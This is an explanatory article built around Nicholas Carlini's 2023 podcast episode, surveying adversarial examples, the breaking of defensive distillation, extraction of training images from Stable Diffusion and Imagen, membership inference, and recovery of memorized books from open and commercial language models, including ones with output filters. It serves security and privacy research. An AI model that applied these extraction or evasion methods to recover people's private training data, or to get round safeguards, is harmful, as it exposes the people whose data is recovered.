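# Nicholas Carlini on the TWIML AI Podcast (2023): privacy and security of generative models

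## The 2023 episode and the idea of an adversarial example

Nicholas Carlini is a computer scientist who attacks machine-learning models to test how secure they are and how much they reveal about their training data. On 27 February 2023 he was Sam Charrington's guest on episode 618 of the TWIML AI Podcast, an interview series about machine learning. He was then a research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Podknife (2023) lists the episode as 43 minutes long.

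According to the episode page, TWIML AI's *Privacy and Security for Stable Diffusion and LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2023), Carlini and the host discussed the state of research on attacks and how privacy problems differ between models that outsiders can only query and models that they can inspect. They talked about privacy attacks on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step from a random pattern, and about how much of their training data these models memorize, or retain closely enough to reproduce. They also discussed data poisoning, in which someone plants or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves.

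The page lists six papers, starting with *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Three concern poisoning: *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* and *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* is about removing repeated text before training. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a way to protect image classifiers. The list ends with a conversation with Nicolas Papernot about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the result of training.

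The page's description misleadingly gives Carlini's "recent paper" as "Extracting Training Data from LLMs" (large language models, the text generators behind chatbots). Carlini presented his paper on that subject in 2021, and TWIML AI probably meant the diffusion paper, which was new in January 2023. No transcript of the episode has turned up, so this account relies on the page and the papers it lists. Carlini moved from Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain, to Anthropic in March 2025, as Willison noted in *Career Update* (2025). He was still there in April 2026 for Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), though his homepage may still give the old employer.

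### What an attacker can reach

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats these as the rules of a game between attacker and defender. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Some goals are also harder than others. It is harder to make a classifier label a cat as a dog than to make it give the cat any wrong label.

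Most of the research below assumes white-box access. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, called this assumption realistic because someone with only black-box access can train a substitute model on the target's outputs, attack the substitute, and then use the same attack on the target, since attacks often transfer between models.

One useful way to sort the attacks is by what the attacker targets. Changing the input to a trained model produces an adversarial example, while changing the training data is called poisoning. Attacks on the secrets in a model include extraction, which recovers training examples from it, and membership inference, which determines whether a given example was in the training data. Adversarial examples are the simplest case of a pattern that Carlini described in *The Adversarial Mind*, an early 2025 interview on The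 Cognitive Revolution. He said that nearly all of his attacks, apart from those where a person simply types prompts, involve choosing a number to raise or lower and a method for doing so.

### Thousands of tiny changes

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The target is usually an image classifier, which takes in pixel values and returns a label. The attacker starts with a picture $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and looks for a picture $x'$ within a fixed distance of $x$ that gets a different label. Carlini and Wagner worked with three distances: the number of pixels that differ ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single value ($L_\infty$). None of them matches human perception perfectly, but the changes can be very small. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3,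 a classifier for large photographs, return any label they chose by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

The gradient tells the attacker which way to push. During training, a gradient records how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight, and the training program moves the weights so as to reduce the error. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the same quantity for the pixels, then moves the pixels so as to increase the error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

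$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any value in the picture may change. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. Later attacks repeat smaller steps and keep each value's total change within $\epsilon$. Carlini said a thousand such steps take a minute or two.

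Why should so little be enough? An invented example with a linear model makes the arithmetic plain. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, comes to 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the model multiplies each number by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one photograph the total is +3, which the standard conversion turns into 95% confidence in "cat". The attacker may move each number by 1/255, one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. One such move shifts the total by about 0.00004. But the attacker moves all the numbers, each in the direction that lowers the total:

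$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

The total drops from +3 to −2.9, and confidence in "cat" from 95% to about 5%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why ordinary camera noise does so little harm and why searching in random directions fails. The attack has such a large effect because it adds up small changes across 150,528 values. With 1,000 values, the best attack under the same limit would move the total by only 0.04.

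Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that the score can move by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. They tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a much bigger change than the one above, though the digits were still readable.

They also proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. That claim has held up less well. Tests reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found networks to be markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The worked example therefore shows that small changes can add up in a model with many inputs, but it does not fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

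### A defence that hid the gradient

Defensive distillation, from the 2015 paper on the episode's list, was an attempt to take the gradient away from the attacker. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores (logits) into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues used a version with a temperature $T$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, runs the training images through it, and keeps the probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", instead of the ordinary label "7". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on the soft labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when that network is in use.

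Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from fitting its training images too tightly. Its output would then vary smoothly, and a small change to a picture would have a small effect. They tested the defence against an attack that changes a limited number of pixels by a large amount. They reported that the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on small colour photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images shifted by less than 1.4 percentage points, and gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (19 July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

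Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation the same month. Their paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), traced the protection to the size of the logits. Training at a temperature of 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. They measured an average magnitude of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the logits are no longer divided and stay that large. If the top label's logit used to lead another's by 5, the other label had $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of the top label's probability. With a lead of 500 it has $e^{-500}$, roughly $10^{-217}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers in common use for neural networks. The computer stores it as zero, and the gradient becomes zero too, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow.

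Adversarial examples still existed close to each image. Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax restores the gradient without changing the logits' ranking. With this and two other small changes, the pixel attack succeeded on 96.4% of digit images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Carlini said in the 2025 interview that computing the gradients in 64-bit arithmetic would also have been enough.

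In their longer paper, from August 2016, Carlini and Wagner introduced new attacks for each of the three distances, and these succeeded on every image. The attacks had to change the images somewhat more when the defence was used, with the average $L_2$ distance rising from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on the photographs. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made no difference to the distance. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradient. They built adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and these transferred to the distilled network. The fast gradient sign method still failed even after the repair, and they could not explain why.

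In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original defence, and proposed a variant. Other defences kept making the same kind of mistake. For *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Carlini, Wagner and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and got around seven. They found that many defences merely made the gradient useless to existing attacks.

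### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A successful attack proves an upper limit on a model's robustness, but a failed one may prove only that the attack was poor. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked designers to work out why an attack fails, and to try attacks aimed at the particular defence. This is necessary because a defender has to commit to a scheme, while the attacker, as Carlini put it in 2025, "goes second" and can spend six months on that one scheme. Poisoning can reverse the order, since the attacker may have to plant the data before anyone trains on it. Cryptographers have long worked on the basis that the attacker goes second. They publish their algorithms and trust the ones that survive years of attempts to break them.

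A serious objection is that worst-case tests may be a poor guide to the dangers real systems face. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, called most of the published defence problems "toy games" with no link to any specific security concern. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate doesn't need invisible changes, because cropping the picture or filming a television screen is enough and viewers put up with it. Industry also seems to have been unmoved. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but found the subject "futuristic".

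The objection is right about frequency. Nobody tampers with most of the pictures that a classifier sees, and the figures in this literature are not estimates of how often a product will fail. But the objection is a much weaker argument for trusting a poor defence. The boxing pirate is less restricted than the attacker in these tests, so a model that cannot withstand changes of 1/255 gives little reason for confidence against someone who can change anything. The tests also help to show how machines differ from people. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that a model with better-than-human accuracy can drop to the level of random guessing under changes that would hardly trouble a person.

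### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The best known defence is still the direct one, adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model to label them correctly. The examples have to come from a strong attack, because models trained against weak attacks fail against better ones. In early 2025, Carlini estimated that this yields 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% accuracy under the kind of attack the model trained on, which is a big improvement on zero. For an attacker, he said, 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76%.

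Figures published in 2026 are similar. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was right on 75.28% of images under a standard battery of attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Its robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), the four strong classifiers were right on between 42% and 62% of larger photographs under attacks that could change each value by half as much.

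Reznik and colleagues tested whether such models had come to classify images more as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time, which is chance, on the images made to split it from another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers did better than chance on images made to divide other models, but still agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, so adversarial training has not closed the gap between human and machine vision.

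Language models make the problem harder to define. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, explains why. Misclassified images are easy to count, but a "harmful" answer has no formal definition, and researchers often use another language model to classify answers. The attacker may write anything, so there is no bound $\epsilon$. Text is made of discrete units that cannot be changed by 1/255, as a pixel can, so gradients are a poor guide and skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss. Companies also change their hosted models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers still get past the safeguards of language models, usually with methods designed for the particular safeguard.

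The paper considers the opposing arguments that newer models are harder to attack than their predecessors, and that work on realistic attackers may look slow only because researchers are now working on the real problem. Rando and colleagues grant that average behaviour may have improved, but see hardly any gain in the worst case, which is what a determined attacker looks for. They would like researchers seeking scientific understanding to return to small, precisely defined problems, such as the one about pixels, which is still unsolved after more than ten years.

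## Extracting training images from diffusion models

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the first paper on the episode's list, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered more than a hundred near-copies of training images from two large image generators, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, and over a thousand from small models they trained themselves. Some researchers had hoped to protect private images, such as medical scans, by publishing generated ones in their place, but this only works if the generator doesn't reproduce the originals.

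### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. At each step of training, the program takes a picture $x$, picks a time step $t$ between 0 and $T$, and mixes the picture with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, which leaves the picture clean, to 0 at $t=T$, which leaves only noise. The network $f_\theta$ receives $x'$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over pictures, time steps and noise:

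$$L(x,t,\varepsilon) = \lVert \varepsilon - f_\theta(x', t) \rVert_2^2$$

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. A text-to-image model also receives a numerical encoding of a caption or prompt, which steers the result. The starting noise depends on a random seed, so the same prompt normally gives a different picture every time.

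Originality plays no part in this loss, and a network that minimized it perfectly would only copy. The best possible guess at the clean picture behind $x'$ is a weighted average of the training pictures, in which picture $x_i$ has a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - \sqrt{a_t}\,x_i \rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

While the noise is heavy, many training pictures share the weight, and their average is a blur. Later, small differences in distance greatly change the weights. If the squared distance to one training picture is 2 less than the squared distance to the next, the nearer picture gets about 7 times the weight when $1-a_t$ is 0.5, and $e^{100}$ times the weight when it is 0.01. The last steps therefore end at a single training picture. Real networks don't reach this perfect minimum, which is why they can produce new pictures.

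### What counts as a copy

Two passages of text either match word for word or they don't, but a generated picture almost never matches another in every pixel. Carlini and colleagues therefore call a training picture $x$ extractable if an efficient procedure that never receives $x$ can get from the model a picture $\hat{x}$ within a set distance $\delta$ of it. Their distance is the root-mean-square difference between the $d$ pixel values:

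$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

An image is *k-eidetic memorized* if it is extractable and the training set contains at most $k$ images within $\delta$ of it. Memorization is hardly surprising when $k$ is large, as with a poster found on thousands of websites. It is more worrying when $k$ is small, because the model can then reproduce an image that appeared only a few times in its training data.

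Stable Diffusion's training data includes a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". Given only her name, the model produced nearly the same photograph, at a distance of 0.031 from the original, so the portrait counts as extracted. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG file moves it by about 0.02. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" also produced an entirely recognizable picture, but it does not count because even the nearest training pictures were more than 0.3 away. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that new pictures of a real person can also harm that person's privacy, but their definition of extraction covers only copies of particular pictures, not what a model has learned about a face.

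### The attack on Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion was the obvious target because its weights and training data were public. It had 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million captioned images. The attack needed only black-box access to the model and the captions of some training images.

Carlini and colleagues first looked for pictures that occurred many times in the data, since earlier work had found that models memorize these far more often. Comparing 160 million pictures pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, and compared the lists. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, for a total of 175 million.

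Carlini and colleagues looked for copies without consulting the originals, by checking whether the 500 pictures generated for each caption resembled one another. A prompt usually fits many pictures, and different seeds produce different ones, so if many seeds produce almost the same picture, the model has probably stored it. They flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. Ordinary distance gave false alarms, for instance when pictures shared a grey background, so they divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the two corresponding tiles that matched worst.

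They compared the candidates with the training data only at this stage. They found 94 pictures within a distance of 0.15 of an original. Checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye, they found another 13 near-copies that the distance rule had missed, for a total of 107. The team's January preprint, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), gives the same two counts but a total of 109, a mistake that later papers have repeated. The version published at the USENIX Security conference in August gives 107.

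The 50 pictures that the seed test ranked highest were all real copies. Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the rest were products, logos or posters. Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. Fewer than one in a million training pictures were extracted, but the search deliberately started from duplicates, so this result doesn't show how often the model memorizes other pictures.

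### Imagen and pictures that occur only once

Imagen was larger, with 2 billion weights, and Google had not released it. Carlini and colleagues prompted it with the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and found 23 memorized ones. They called this 2.3% rate much higher than Stable Diffusion's, which was 94 in 350,000, or 0.03%. The two rates are not comparable, because the Imagen test covered only the top 1,000 images, where memorization is most likely, while the Stable Diffusion test covered the top 350,000. If 23 of the 94 came from Stable Diffusion's own top 1,000, the two models would have the same rate over that range.

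A second test compares the two models more fairly. Carlini and colleagues looked for outliers, pictures whose CLIP embeddings were far from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most extreme outliers, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its top 10,000. None of the three had a duplicate in the training data, so a model can memorize a picture that occurs only once. Imagen was bigger, trained for longer and had fewer pictures to learn from, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences.

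### A thousand small pictures

For controlled experiments, Carlini and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the set, and generated about a million pictures in all. They compared these directly with the training data, which an outside attacker could not do. A fixed distance threshold failed here because almost every supposed match was a blue sky or a green landscape. Instead, they counted a generated picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training picture than to other similar ones. They found copies of 1,280 different training pictures, about 2.5% of the set. Removing near-duplicates before training only reduced the number to 986.

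Membership inference is a more modest goal than extraction, since the attacker already has the picture and only wants to know whether it was in the training set. The answer can still be sensitive if, say, the whole set shows cancer patients. Training reduces the loss on the training pictures, so a low loss is a clue, but some pictures have a low loss in any model. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues trained "shadow" models on random halves of the data. For each picture, they fitted one bell curve to the losses from models trained on it and another to the losses from models that weren't, then checked which curve better matched the loss in the target model.

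The attack depends on the amount of noise, because predicting the noise is easy for any picture when there is very little and impossible when there is too much. At step 100 of 1,000, the attack recognized 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Attacks on the best image classifiers recognized less than 20% at the same false-alarm rate. This attack is harder to carry out than the one on Stable Diffusion because it needs white-box access and similar data for the shadow models. But it shows that a model can carry traces of most of its training pictures even if an attacker can reproduce only a few. As the models improved over the course of training, the share of training pictures recognized rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

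Carlini and colleagues also compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns noise into a picture in one pass, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradients and never receives a training picture. Using a million generated pictures per model, Carlini and colleagues recovered between 49 and 150 training pictures from each of five published GANs, and 232 and 301 from two published diffusion models. The best GAN and the best diffusion model had the same score on a standard measure of picture quality, but they recovered twice as many training pictures from the diffusion model. This is good evidence that the training method affects how many pictures can be extracted, though it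 comes from one set of tiny pictures.

GANs and diffusion models also tended to memorize the same pictures. One GAN memorized 361 pictures, and 244 of them were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had memorized. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 10, so some pictures must be inherently easier to memorize.

### Were the copies too rare to matter?

Some early readers thought the Stable Diffusion result showed how little the model had memorized. An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *Stable Diffusion 'Memorizes' Some Images, Sparking Privacy Concerns*, cited the 0.03% hit rate and the model's size of about 2 gigabytes, compared with 160 million training pictures. It concluded that any memorization was "small, rare, and very difficult to accidentally extract". A United Nations University blog post called the result "statistically insignificant", though it warned that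 rates could rise greatly.

The model file is two gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per training picture, so it can't contain them all. It could still contain some, since a hundred pictures of 50 kilobytes each would take up only 5 megabytes, a quarter of one percent of the file.

The 175 million generations measure the effort of searching without knowing which captions would work. The test flagged a caption only if at least 10 of its 500 pictures matched one another, so a person who types one of the successful captions can expect a copy at least once in 50 tries. Most people will never type one, and to that extent the report was right about accidents.

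Privacy also depends more on the worst case than on the average. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases the model. If an attacker recovered a hundred patients' scans, those patients would take little comfort in knowing that the other scans were safe. This answers the objection in principle, but the attack on Stable Diffusion achieved less than this. The pictures it recovered were already all over the web, and the search for outliers found nothing. The evidence that a picture used only once is at risk comes from Imagen and the small models.

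The count of 107 was a minimum, because Carlini and colleagues had tried the captions of about 0.2% of the training pictures. Webster's *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (May 2023) reported extracting a similar number with about 2,000 times fewer runs of the network. Webster had noticed that memorized captions can give a recognizable picture after a single denoising step, while other captions give only a blur. With access to the denoising network, Webster needed just one run per caption to measure how strongly the model altered pure noise. With black-box access, Webster made four one-step pictures per caption and checked whether the same edges appeared in all of them.

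Webster also found "template" copies, which reproduce most of a training image but vary one part, such as the colour of a carpet in a furniture advertisement. The original method would have missed many of these.

| Model | Exact copies | Template copies | Copies of a picture with a different caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd | 2 | 15 | 0 |
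| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Webster tested DeepFloyd and Midjourney only with prompts that had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1, and did the Midjourney tests by hand. Still, Midjourney, a commercial model whose weights and training data are secret, also produced copies. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd were trained on deduplicated data, which seems to have removed most exact copies but fewer of the templates, since a simple filter doesn't match two advertisements that show different carpets.

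By 2026 an attacker no longer needed captions. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) started with a picture or pure noise, partly noised it, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoise it, and repeated this up to 10,000 times without a prompt. The picture kept changing until it settled into a scene that persisted for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Many of these scenes were stock photographs, logos and shop advertisements that a reverse image search found on the web.

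Sharma and Martiniani also steered the process with prompts and then removed them. In four of five runs, the Lotz portrait stayed fixed for all 1,000 further rounds. A picture prompted with "Abbey Road album cover", which had never matched the real cover exactly, drifted away within a few rounds. This supports the distinction Carlini and colleagues drew with Lotz and Obama, and the test doesn't depend on a chosen distance. Sharma and Martiniani did not try to count everything the model had memorized, so the total for Stable Diffusion is still unknown.

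### When and why models memorize

Even if perfect training leads to copying, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion models usually avoid it largely because copying starts late in training. The researchers trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small grey portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A model with 4 million weights produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many portraits it was trained on, but produced copies only after about 300 steps per portrait. Copying would therefore start at around 300,000 steps with 1,000 portraits and around 3 million with 10,000, and a developer who stopped training between the 100,000-step mark and that point would get good new faces without copies.

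The delay before copying grew with the number of portraits even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole set in every training step, so that the model saw each portrait equally often whatever the size of the set. Seeing each portrait less often therefore doesn't fully explain why a larger set delays copying. They think the network first learns the broad, smooth features that all the portraits share, and only much later the sharp detail around each one. Larger models reached both stages sooner. A model trained on enough pictures for its size never memorizes at all, because it lacks the capacity to represent every one.

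This helps to explain why most of Stable Diffusion's output is new, but not why it copied about a hundred pictures and not millions of others. Duplicates are part of the reason. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) attributes the copying partly to how version 1.4 handles text. The model always reads 77 units of text, and it fills up a short prompt by repeating the marker for the end of the text. That marker carries a summary of the whole prompt, so the model receives a short prompt's summary dozens of times. All the known memorized prompts were shorter than 40 units. When Kim and No replaced the padding and blanked out the remaining end marker, the model stopped producing the copies, without retraining or loss of quality.

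Kim and No noted that Stable Diffusion 2.1 no longer pads prompts this way and makes far fewer exact copies. That comparison alone proves little, because version 2 was also trained on deduplicated data. Their experiments on version 1.4, in which only the text changed, are better evidence. They added that nobody had systematically examined newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX for memorization, so the best-documented results are still for a model from 2022.

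### Ordinary pictures or unusual ones?

The 2023 experiments suggested that unusual pictures are most at risk. The evidence includes the three outliers from Imagen and membership inference on CIFAR-10, which worked slightly better for outliers (95.6%) than for typical pictures (94.1%). Nasr and colleagues reported that the easiest pictures to detect all looked very unlike the rest. The hardest were duplicates, because it hardly makes sense to ask which of two identical pictures the model trained on.

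Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings, built using some rules much more often than others, and recorded when each string first appeared in a model's output. Strings made of common parts appeared first. They found the same pattern with 10,000 CelebA portraits, judging how ordinary each face was from 40 labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick".

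But *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, June 2026) found that models copied isolated pictures most, on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Cars and trucks, which vary a lot, were copied more than planes and ships, which mostly share a blue background. Portraits with hats were copied more than those without. Merger and Goldt explain this with the weighted average described above. Where training pictures lie close together, the model blends several of them, but an isolated picture has no close neighbors to be blended with.

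The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups measured different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured when a copy first appears. Merger and Goldt measured what share of the outputs nearest to a given training image were copies. Suppose a model generates 100,000 faces. Five hundred are nearest to a very ordinary training face, and 10 of those (2%) are copies. Five are nearest to an unusual face, and two of those (40%) are copies. The unusual face has a much higher rate of copying, but a copy of the ordinary face will probably appear first, because there are 10 of them and only two of the unusual one.

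This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also measured how often models reproduced parts of strings, subtracted the matches expected by chance, and still found that models reproduced the common parts first. The two groups also meant different things by "unusual". A face with ordinary labels can still have pixels very different from those of every other picture. Measuring both quantities in the same models throughout training would settle more. For now, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues go too far in claiming to have decided the question in favour of common examples, since their evidence concerns the order in which copies appear. Their experiment does show, importantly for protection, that models can copy artificial strings that occur only once in the training data.

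## Memorized text and the protection of training data

Language models copy text, much as diffusion models copy pictures, because reproducing the training data lowers the training loss. A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. For most passages this only improves the model's predictions in general, but for some, nearly all the probability ends up on a single continuation, and the model produces the passage word for word.

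The probability of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the first $a$ tokens of a passage $z$ serve as the prompt and the next $j$ tokens are the target. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, write the probability as

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

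If the target is 50 tokens long and each token has a probability of 50%, the model will produce the whole target about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. At 90% per token, it will produce it about once in 200. A long exact copy is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words, as the field's minimum for claiming that a model has memorized something.

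### With and without the original text

Researchers usually measure memorization by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it reproduces the text that follows. This test, called "discoverable extraction", is closer to an audit than an attack because the tester already has the text, and it can reveal passages that a stranger would never obtain. But an attacker may know how a document begins without knowing the rest, as with a hospital form that always opens with the patient's name.

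Carlini and others showed in 2020 that an attacker could extract memorized text without already having the original. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, no meaningful prompt and searched its output for training text. They checked 1,800 suspicious passages by hand, looking each one up on the web, and about 600 were memorized. The team had picked the likeliest passages from a much larger set, so this one-third share doesn't measure how often GPT-2 copies. The model had also memorized more than these 600 passages. Carlini wrote in 2025 that the team stopped there because the checking was slow and a few hundred cases had already proved the point.

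A 2022 follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted models with the real beginnings of training passages. Larger models memorized more, and a tenfold increase in size added about 19 percentage points to the share of test passages that a model completed exactly. Passages repeated in the training data were memorized more often. Models also completed more passages when given longer prompts. A model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. The test set deliberately included many repeated passages, so these percentages are much higher than the rate for ordinary training text.

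### Whole books in downloadable models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. They used the first half of each window as the prompt and counted the second half as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%. Many of the models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books.

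Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but the share varied widely between books. The extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author was suing Meta, was extracted from any of the models.

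Memorization depends on the developer's training choices as well as on model size. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. Prompt length again made a large difference. Llama reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on novels published after Llama's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold, which is good evidence that the method detects memorization rather than skilful guessing.

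All of these tests required a copy of the book. Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract *Harry Potter* without one. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, adding only chapter headings. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They called this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

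The type of model may matter too. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that start with blanks and fill in the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. Given the same opening text, these models reproduced much less memorized personal information than ordinary language models. Exact copies became more likely when the models filled in fewer tokens at each step, which is a setting users can change.

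### Models behind an interface

Commercial chatbots add training and filters that are meant to prevent copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

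| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

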